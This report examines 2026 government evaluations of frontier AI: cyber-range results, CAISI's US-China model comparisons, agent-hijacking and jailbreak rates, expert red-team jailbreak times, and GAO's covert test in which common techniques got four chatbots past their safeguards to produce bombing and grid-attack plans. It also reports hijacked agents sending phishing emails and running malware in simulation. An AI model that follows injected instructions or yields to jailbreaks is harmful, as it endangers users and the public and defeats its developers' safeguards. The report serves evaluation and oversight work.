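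How the models got in may matter more than how long they took. UK AISI reported that both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses about the network, running experiments to check them, and building or repairing their own tools. The institute had not seen this on its ranges before. A model can get far on a range with a planted route by trying known techniques until one works. A model that can find a route nobody planted is a greater threat to networks that have fixed the well-known flaws.

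Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Zero Energy now has the same problem as the short tasks, because a future model can't beat 12 out of 12. Until UK AISI makes the range harder, it can show further progress only if models finish it faster or more cheaply.

### How much closer Zero Energy comes to a real attack

Zero Energy largely resolves the objection about the planted route. It only partly resolves the objection about defenders, because it had automated security controls but no team watching the network and responding. UK AISI accepts that the test therefore doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network.

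A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can move through a hardened network, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

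The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This could bias the result in either direction, because a smaller network is simpler to explore but offers fewer ways in, and there were no employees to trick into giving away passwords. Internet access was off throughout, so the models could not get outside information or reach real targets. In a July 2026 incident, by contrast, agents took action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test.

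UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. That is the right choice for a capability test, but the released model may refuse the same requests from the public. OpenAI said it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access. UK AISI tests separately whether such safeguards can be bypassed, as it did with GPT-5.5.

The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is fair for the range itself, where a better set-up could only have improved the models' times and costs. It does not apply to live networks, where defenders could push the success rate well below 12 out of 12.

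OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal. UK AISI considers that its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models, mainly because of the second condition. That seems reasonable if "hardened" means carefully designed and configured, but if it also means that someone is monitoring the targets for attacks, Zero Energy can't show whether the models meet the condition.

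A private test suggests that some targets were still too hard for AI models in September. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported results on challenges that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". These results don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which came later.

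### What the National Cyber Security Centre concluded

The NCSC responded the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British organisations' networks. The most exposed are those that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme of basic protections, or of the NCSC's more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. The agency added that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

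This claim is more modest than many of the headlines, and the evidence supports it. If a model can get through a carefully built network that nobody is monitoring, it can probably get through a carelessly built one, and many organisations have no one on duty overnight. The claim that attacks would be detectable is less well supported, because neither Zero Energy nor the earlier ranges tested it. Detection also helps only if someone acts on the alert in time.

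Real attacks so far look more ordinary than the Zero Energy runs. A week earlier, the NCSC had reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploited known weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. AI let them work faster, at greater scale, more persistently and at lower cost. The ranges measure whether a model can complete a difficult attack alone, but a model can do a good deal of harm long before it can do that.

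The NCSC's advice reflects both kinds of threat. The agency told organisations to take systems off the internet where they can, to patch the rest within hours instead of days, and to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also expects open-weight models, which trail the frontier by some months, to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. Anyone will then be able to download a model with that ability and run it without the developer's filters or vetting.

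## US comparisons of Chinese and American models

The NCSC's forecast for 2027 depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. The best open-weight models come from China, and CAISI has published evaluations comparing them with American models. It tests models from both countries on the same benchmarks, and in 2026 it began converting the scores into a lag in months. Some of its reports also cover price, security and political censorship.

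### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

CAISI's first comparison, in September 2025, covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports the results of 19 benchmarks that CAISI ran on three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss). The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

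CAISI compared what models cost to run at a similar level of performance on 13 benchmarks, and found that one American model cost less than DeepSeek's V3.1, despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* identified the American model as GPT-5 mini, which cost 35 percent less on average.

The security tests covered agent hijacking and jailbreaking. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent follow them instead of its user's. NIST reported that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. The ratio alone doesn't show how often the attack works, since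 12 times could mean 12 percent against 1 or 60 against 5. For jailbreaking, NIST gave the rates themselves. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

CAISI also asked politically sensitive questions and counted how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many such claims as the American models.

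In December 2025, CAISI published a shorter evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It judged the model the most capable from China at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and 7 percent when it asked in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

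Kimi K2 Thinking's performance relative to GPT-5 varied by benchmark. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40 percent and GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3 and GPT-5 scored 89.8. On problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly higher, with 93.1 percent to GPT-5's 91.8.

### One score from many benchmarks

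Averaging percentages like these is a crude way to compare models, because a few points on a test where every model scores near the top can represent more ability than the same few points on a harder test. In 2026 CAISI adopted an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. CAISI treats the AI models as the students and the benchmark tasks as the questions.

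If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. The chance approaches 100 percent as θ rises above δ and approaches zero as θ falls below it. CAISI looks for the values of θ and δ that best fit its record of which models solved which tasks. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. The models don't all have to attempt the same tasks, as long as enough of the tasks overlap.

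CAISI reports ability in points, on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. CAISI (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026, a score of 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a task (10^(460/400)).

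Take a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80 percent of the time. Its odds are 80 to 20, or 4. DeepSeek V4's odds are 4 divided by 14, or about 0.28, which is a chance of 0.28/1.28, or 22 percent. The same 14-fold gap looks very different on easier and harder tasks:

| GPT-5.5's chance of solving the task | DeepSeek V4's chance |
|---|---|
| 99% | 88% |
| 80% | 22% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 1% |

A 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 91 percent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* incorrectly described it as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task, which is impossible for a model that already solves the task half the time.

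The method assumes that a single number describes a model's ability at everything, which implies that a model with a higher score is more likely to solve every task. But DeepSeek V4, at 800, did slightly better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6, at 999, on four of the nine benchmarks, three in mathematics and one in science. It did much worse on hacking, abstract reasoning and one of the two software tests. CAISI chose this version of item response theory because it is simple and predicts results well. It may predict well on average, but a buyer who wants a model for one kind of work should still look at the scores for that kind of work.

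### From points to months

To measure the lag, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. It keeps only the models that beat every earlier model from the same country and fits a straight line to each country's remaining models. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, which shows how long ago the American line was at the level the Chinese line has now reached.

This method puts the best American models roughly 8 months ahead of the best Chinese ones. A direct comparison gives the same result, since DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier.

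CAISI gives DeepSeek V4's score a margin of error of 28 points. If GPT-5 also scores about 800, the best American score rose by 460 points in the 8 months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, 28 points is about half a month of progress. The rate from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 is slower, about 33 points a month, but the margin is still less than a month. Chance variation in the scores therefore has little effect on the estimated lag, while the choice of benchmarks can have a much larger effect.

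### Why DeepSeek's own figures implied 2 months

CAISI also looked at the benchmark results that DeepSeek had published, and read them as showing that DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only 2 months old. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, made a more modest claim, that the model was about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier in reasoning.

On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 is 199 points above DeepSeek V4, or about three times the odds. That is enough to turn an 8-month lag into a 2-month one, and a different set of benchmarks could easily move a model that far. Here are the results on all nine of CAISI's benchmarks, in percent:

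| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, not public) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
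| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |

DeepSeek V4 nearly matches the American models in mathematics and science but trails them badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's report did not include those three benchmarks.

Two of the three benchmarks are non-public, and those deserve more weight because a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. A lack of memorized answers can't fully explain DeepSeek V4's low scores, though, because the model also did poorly on the public benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond. It may be weaker at long tasks that require using tools.

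CAISI weights its five domains equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test it ran on DeepSeek V4, counted for as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together. Equal weights are a reasonable choice, but a company that wants an AI model to help with accounts or chemistry might weight the domains differently.

### GLM-5.2

The next Chinese model CAISI assessed was GLM-5.2, which Beijing-based Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI (2026) published the results on 17 July, after Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* covered a reported order to pause CAISI's public reports.

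CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Those dates imply a lag of about 6 months overall and 4 months in hacking.

CAISI's estimate of China's overall gap fell from 8 months for DeepSeek V4 to 6 months for GLM-5.2 two months later. At least some of the apparent catching up probably came from a change of benchmarks. The 15 benchmarks behind the GLM-5.2 estimate don't include ARC-AGI-2 or any other test of abstract reasoning, which was one of DeepSeek V4's weakest areas. On the benchmarks that CAISI ran on both models, GLM-5.2 was clearly better only at hacking, where it scored 39 percent on CTF-Archive-Diamond to DeepSeek V4's 32. On the others,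 the two models were within about two points of each other.

GLM-5.2's security results were much better than DeepSeek's earlier ones. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, picked the one that worked best in each situation, and never hijacked the model. It then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to the model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. This second test used only one type of attack with one goal.

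GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI used a jailbreak, but it did not refuse any of 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on software and had no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

CAISI points out that these tests measure only how easily someone can misuse the model by typing requests, not what happens after someone alters it to stop refusing. A business can therefore use the refusal rates to predict how the unaltered model will respond to customers, but the rates give little assurance about misuse by a determined criminal.

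### Kimi K3 and the gap in hacking ability

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, which alarmed many people in Washington. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The article appeared in a newspaper owned by Alibaba, which had also just released a new model.

CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability and published their results within a week. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 well behind the best American models and ahead of GLM-5.2. The tested model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

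Most of the evidence came from ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. The model gets a vulnerable version of the software and must build the most powerful attack it can. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The most serious outcome is an attack that can run any code on the target. The leading American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

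On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

The two institutes rightly called the assessment preliminary. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. ExploitBench scores also vary with how testers run the benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent in CAISI's own report, with a standard error of 0.9, and 24 percent in the joint assessment, a difference that chance alone doesn't easily explain.

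The Decoder suggested why Kimi K3 might do well in general but poorly at hacking. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have seen few good examples of hacking. This explanation is plausible, but the tests weren't designed to check it. GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern, lagging less in hacking than overall.

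UK AISI had just published its own estimate of the gap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. UK AISI's method, simpler than CAISI's, is to find the closed frontier model that performs about as well as the open-weight one and count the months between their release dates.

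UK AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, allowing five attempts per task, each with up to 2.5 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched models released 4 months before it, and DeepSeek V4 matched one released 5 months before it. The matches were the same when UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task on its full suite. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost 7 months older.

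DeepSeek V4 did worse on that cyber range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and not a frontier model in hacking even when it was new. This puts DeepSeek V4 more than 7 months behind the frontier on that test, so the estimate of 4 to 7 months describes GLM-5.2 better than it does both models. UK AISI treats its cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

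### How other estimates compare

Several organisations outside government have estimated the gap. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. It found separately that the best open-weight models had been about 4 months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Two of the experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) also put the American lead at about 7 months.

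| Estimate by | Models | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | Five domains | About 8 |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | DeepSeek V4 | Reasoning | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | General index | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General index | 4 on average |

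CAISI's estimate of 8 months is at the high end but consistent with the others. Sources differ more on the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 shows the gap growing over time, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady. Both could be right if they measure different things, since a steady lag of 7 months corresponds to a growing difference in ability when models everywhere improve faster.

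Any single estimate of the gap also goes out of date quickly. Kimi K3 seemed to reduce the US lead to weeks, but four months later *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months. The gap changes abruptly whenever either country releases a strong model, and a company may hold a finished model back for months before releasing it.

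### Objections to the comparisons

The harshest criticism of the 2025 evaluation came from Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, who called it "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He has a stake in the dispute because he makes models without the usual refusals, but several of his objections deserve an answer.

He complained that nobody outside CAISI can reproduce its results on private benchmarks. That is true, and outsiders have to trust that CAISI wrote fair questions and marked the answers properly. NIST's face recognition tests have the same drawback, because they also keep the answers from developers. The DeepSeek V4 results give some grounds for trust. The gap appears on a public hacking benchmark as well as on the private tests, and ARC-AGI-2 belongs to an outside foundation. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond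 to check that it was running the model correctly. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower.

A tester could still run dozens of benchmarks and report only those that make a rival look bad. CAISI says that it committed to its overall suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results. Even if that is true, a tester can choose a suite in advance that it expects to favour one side. CAISI changed its suite between evaluating DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, and the change probably helped GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, which is some evidence against deliberate bias.

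CAISI compared DeepSeek V4's cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because it excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent more. CAISI listed this result, which reverses the 2025 finding, among its key findings.

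UK AISI's figures show how much a cost comparison depends on which American model is used. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4 cost $0.28 per task, while Opus 4.5, an older American flagship with similar hacking ability, cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI excluded models with high prices per token, which ensured that its American model would be a close competitor on price. Its result can therefore help a buyer decide whether a cheap American model would do instead of DeepSeek V4, but it is not a comparison with American models in general.

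Hartford also accused NIST of confusing two ways of using DeepSeek. The company's app sends data to servers in China, but downloading the model and running it locally does not. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 on cloud servers it controlled, so its results apply most directly to businesses that host the models themselves. CAISI warned that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. A company could, for example, add filters that make its service harder to jailbreak or more heavily censored.

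Hosting a model locally keeps data away from the developer, but it doesn't rule out hidden flaws in the model. None of the benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 assessment tests for backdoors, although searching for them is part of CAISI's remit. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Hartford is right that the 2025 evaluation presented no evidence of a backdoor, which is a reason not to claim that one exists but is weak evidence that none does.

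He also complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models. CAISI had included gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, but one model is not enough to tell whether the security problems were typical of open-weight models or particular to DeepSeek.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went much further than the findings when he announced the 2025 results. He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that this weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The first statement is fair for hacking, where V3.1 solved 40 percent of the Cybench tasks and GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent, but wrong for general knowledge, where V3.1 was less than a point behind GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro. The second doesn't follow from tests of three models from one company, and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking has since shown that Chinese models differ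 considerably. A Republican congressman nevertheless hoped that the evaluation would win support for a ban on DeepSeek on government devices, according to Axios.

CAISI's later announcements contain no such comments and use more careful language. The reports on DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also contain no results on censorship or party narratives, although the president's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study these topics and publish its evaluations "as appropriate". In August, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda (Khanna, 2026).

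## Tests of safety measures by deliberate attack

To measure how often DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 refused malicious requests, CAISI worked through a set list and counted the answers. A red team attacking a model's safeguards instead keeps changing its approach until the model produces something it is supposed to withhold, or until the team runs out of time.

Attackers usually face several layers of defence. Besides training models to refuse harmful requests and monitoring conversations with filters, some developers ban users who misbehave, and some pay outsiders to report new attacks. These defences share the difficulty that generative AI can't easily tell a harmless request from a malicious one, as GAO's *Malicious use of generative AI* explains. The same publication reports that NIST and others have found that no AI system can be fully secured.

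### What a success proves and what a failure proves

As in tests of ability, a success proves more than a failure. One successful attack establishes that the safety measures have a weakness, as long as the testers check that the system gave a real answer and not nonsense. If an attack fails, that shows only that these testers found no weakness in the time they had.

A team that finds no way through a system's safeguards in a 40-hour week may still be able to break them in two working days on average. Suppose the testers have the same chance of finding a way through in every hour they work, and that a search takes *T* hours on average. The chance that they find nothing in *t* hours is then e^(−*t*/*T*). If they find nothing in 40 hours, they can rule out (at the usual 95 percent level) only values of *T* below about 13 hours, because e^(−40/13.4) is about 5 percent. In general, an unsuccessful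 search rules out only average search times of up to about a third of its own length.

Even that limit applies only to people as skilled and inventive as the testers. After release, a popular model has millions of users, and if one of them finds a method and posts it online, others can copy it.

UK AISI has reported how many hours its experts needed to get past an AI system's safety measures. Laboratories rate safes in a similar way, by how many minutes they resist attack, because a skilled person with enough time can open any safe.

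### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) said that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems answered forbidden questions nearly as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Accuracy matters because a jailbreak that made a model give wrong answers about chemistry would be of little use to someone trying to make poison.

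The institute also found that some systems had become much harder to break. It compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. The second model took over 7 hours of expert work, roughly 40 times as long, and the team had to invent a new universal jailbreak.

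Each figure comes from a single test, so some of the difference could be luck. If the two models were equally hard to break and the chance of success were constant over time, there would be about a 1 in 43 chance that the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first. That is unlikely, but less so than the phrase "40 times harder" suggests. The kind of attack is better evidence of a real difference, because experts would be unlikely to spend seven hours inventing a jailbreak if a published one had worked.

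Seven hours is only about one working day. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop such an attack, but a novice could copy a jailbreak from a web forum without spending that time. The protection this delay provides therefore depends partly on how quickly the developer notices a jailbreak in circulation and blocks it.

The 40-fold figure also comes from one of the best-defended areas. UK AISI reported that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. The same model could be hard to break on biology and much easier on other subjects, because some monitoring programs check for only one kind of misuse. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak at all. The institute didn't name the systems, so buyers can learn that products differ a great deal, but not which to choose.

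UK AISI found almost no relationship between how capable models are and how well they resist attack. It compared models' scores on GPQA, the science benchmark that CAISI also uses, with their resistance to attacks taken from a public competition. Differences in GPQA score accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute's explanation is that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them.

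Work on safeguards achieves less with open-weight models, because users can strip the safeguards out and the developer can't repair copies already downloaded. The cost of building a model of any given ability also falls quickly, so UK AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. It thinks they can delay it, which gives defenders time to prepare after an ability first appears and before anyone can use it cheaply. On that view, a model that takes seven hours to jailbreak is an improvement on one that takes ten minutes, even though both failed the test.

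### GPT-5.5 and the version nobody checked

In spring 2026, UK AISI tested both the hacking ability and the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test, including those in which GPT-5.5 acted as an agent over several steps.

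OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. A configuration fault prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version resisted attack, as Digital Watch also reported.

UK AISI established that GPT-5.5's earlier safeguards had a general weakness, and experts could break them in six hours. OpenAI has since changed the set-up, but UK AISI has no finding about the final version, so there is no independent evidence that the change fixed the problem.

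The same difficulty affects any model that people use over the internet. The developer runs the filters on its own computers and can change them overnight without renaming the model. An update might fix the weakness that the testers found, fix only part of it or create another. A test result therefore applies only to one version on one date, and a careful report gives both. Results for an open-weight model last longer in one respect, because the downloaded file stays the same until somebody alters it.

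The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the seven for the other model each come from a single search, and one test concerned hacking while the other concerned biology. A difference of about an hour therefore does not show that GPT-5.5's safeguards were weaker.

### Repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers cooperate with these attacks because they want to learn about weaknesses before criminals exploit them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced that CAISI and UK AISI, working together, had identified security issues in both companies' systems. The companies made what NIST called "concrete security improvements" as a result.

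OpenAI worked with UK AISI between May and August 2025 on the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The aim was to stop the models from giving step-by-step help with weapons, especially biological ones. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave the institute prototype safeguards, versions of the models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to internal monitoring models. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its Claude models at different stages of development and to the classifiers it uses to detect jailbreaks.

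Testers with an unguarded version of the model can compare its answers with those they get through a jailbreak, which shows how much the jailbreak reduces accuracy. With access to the monitoring models, they can attack one layer at a time and tell the developer which one failed. Ordinary attackers have neither kind of access, which probably also makes testers faster. If a team with this access needs seven hours, an equally skilled outsider would probably need more.

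NIST's announcement disclosed much less than the testers must have learned. It is three paragraphs long and doesn't describe a single flaw, test or success rate. It leaves the two companies to describe their own repairs, referring readers to their blog posts, and doesn't mention whether the government testers attacked the systems again afterwards. Testers have a good reason to keep an attack secret until the developer has blocked it. The case for secrecy is weaker after that, although a detailed account might still help someone attack a different company's model.

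A retest would matter because a repair that stops a known attack may fix the underlying weakness or only block that attack's particular wording. The quickest way to find out is to let the same people try again.

### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, GAO's auditors tested AI models themselves, which they don't usually do. They used the four most popular chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) without telling the companies. GAO reported the results in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), which it finished in October and released on 18 November. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, had asked for the work.

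The investigators discussed possible scenarios with experts and chose two, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each. All four chatbots resisted in some way, such as by refusing, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators overcame this resistance every time with what GAO calls common techniques, and each chatbot produced a plan in under 12 hours.

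GAO identified the chatbots only as Platforms A to D in its results. It also redacted information about the models, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), so readers can't tell which version of ChatGPT or Claude the investigators used, or which company's product gave which plan. The secrecy makes the results harder to misuse, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test on the same versions or comparing the four products.

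GAO judged success by whether each plan included a method, a place and a time, and enough information to plan and carry out an attack. All four plans named a method and specific targets. Both bombing plans gave an exact date and time, while one of the grid plans gave only a season. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance of the suggested places and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad. It also took advice on which parts it could check safely, so whether a plan was "viable" is partly a matter of expert judgement.

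The investigators ran the test once on each of the four chatbots, and the attempt worked every time. This proves that each chatbot had a weakness, but it doesn't show how often an attempt would work. One success in one attempt is consistent with any true success rate above 2.5 percent, by the exact method that the hacking results required. If all four chatbots had the same success rate, it would have to be about 40 percent or higher to be consistent with four successes in four attempts. However, these were skilled attempts, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

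Covert testing has an advantage over UK AISI's cooperative testing because it covers everything that happens to a real customer, including what the company does afterwards. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reported that one chatbot's operator locked GAO's account, but only after the chatbot had provided the information. Another erased parts of a conversation about the grid, possibly by mistake. Locking an account late doesn't keep the information from the user, though it could still help if the company also alerted the police.

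### What the companies replied

All four companies told GAO that they continually test their systems, have several layers of security, and had strengthened their models and safeguards since the spring. That may well be true, in which case the results were about half a year out of date when the public saw them. GAO's Kevin Walsh nevertheless told reporters that the technology "in its current state" can be dangerous. The tests can support that statement about the spring versions, but supporting it about the November versions would require repeating them.

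SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, objected that GAO had used a paid American account, a type it said has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. This objection narrows the finding, since a free or foreign account might have met more resistance. But it does little to rebut the finding, because an attacker in the United States can buy a subscription as easily as an auditor can.

The most serious objection was that GAO had no control group. Without one, the companies argued, the test couldn't show whether the investigators would have found the same material with a search engine.

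### Whether a viable plan adds danger

GAO accepts that the information wasn't new but argues that the chatbots assembled it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The hours are a measurement, but "weeks or months" appears to be an estimate, because GAO's listed methods don't include timing anyone who worked without a chatbot.

The companies' safeguards reacted to GAO's prompts, so the companies evidently mean to withhold at least some of this material. Common techniques defeated those safeguards in all four cases. That finding doesn't need a control group, but a claim that chatbots make attacks more likely does, because it compares the world with chatbots to the world without them.

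Parts of the plans probably added little, since anyone can look up when a convention centre will be full. The technical parts may have added more, because an unskilled person may struggle to tell correct instructions from wrong ones online, and a chatbot will answer follow-up questions. GAO said that at least one platform gave enough information to help someone avoid detection and build a very large bomb. If that person could not have worked this out alone, the added danger is considerable, even though every fact was already public.

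A fairer comparison would assign investigators at random to a chatbot or a search engine, give both groups 12 hours and have the bomb squad commander grade the plans without knowing which tool each investigator had used. Uplift studies make comparisons of this kind. Even then, the comparison would test only the plans, and someone with a good plan still has to get the materials, build the device and avoid arrest.

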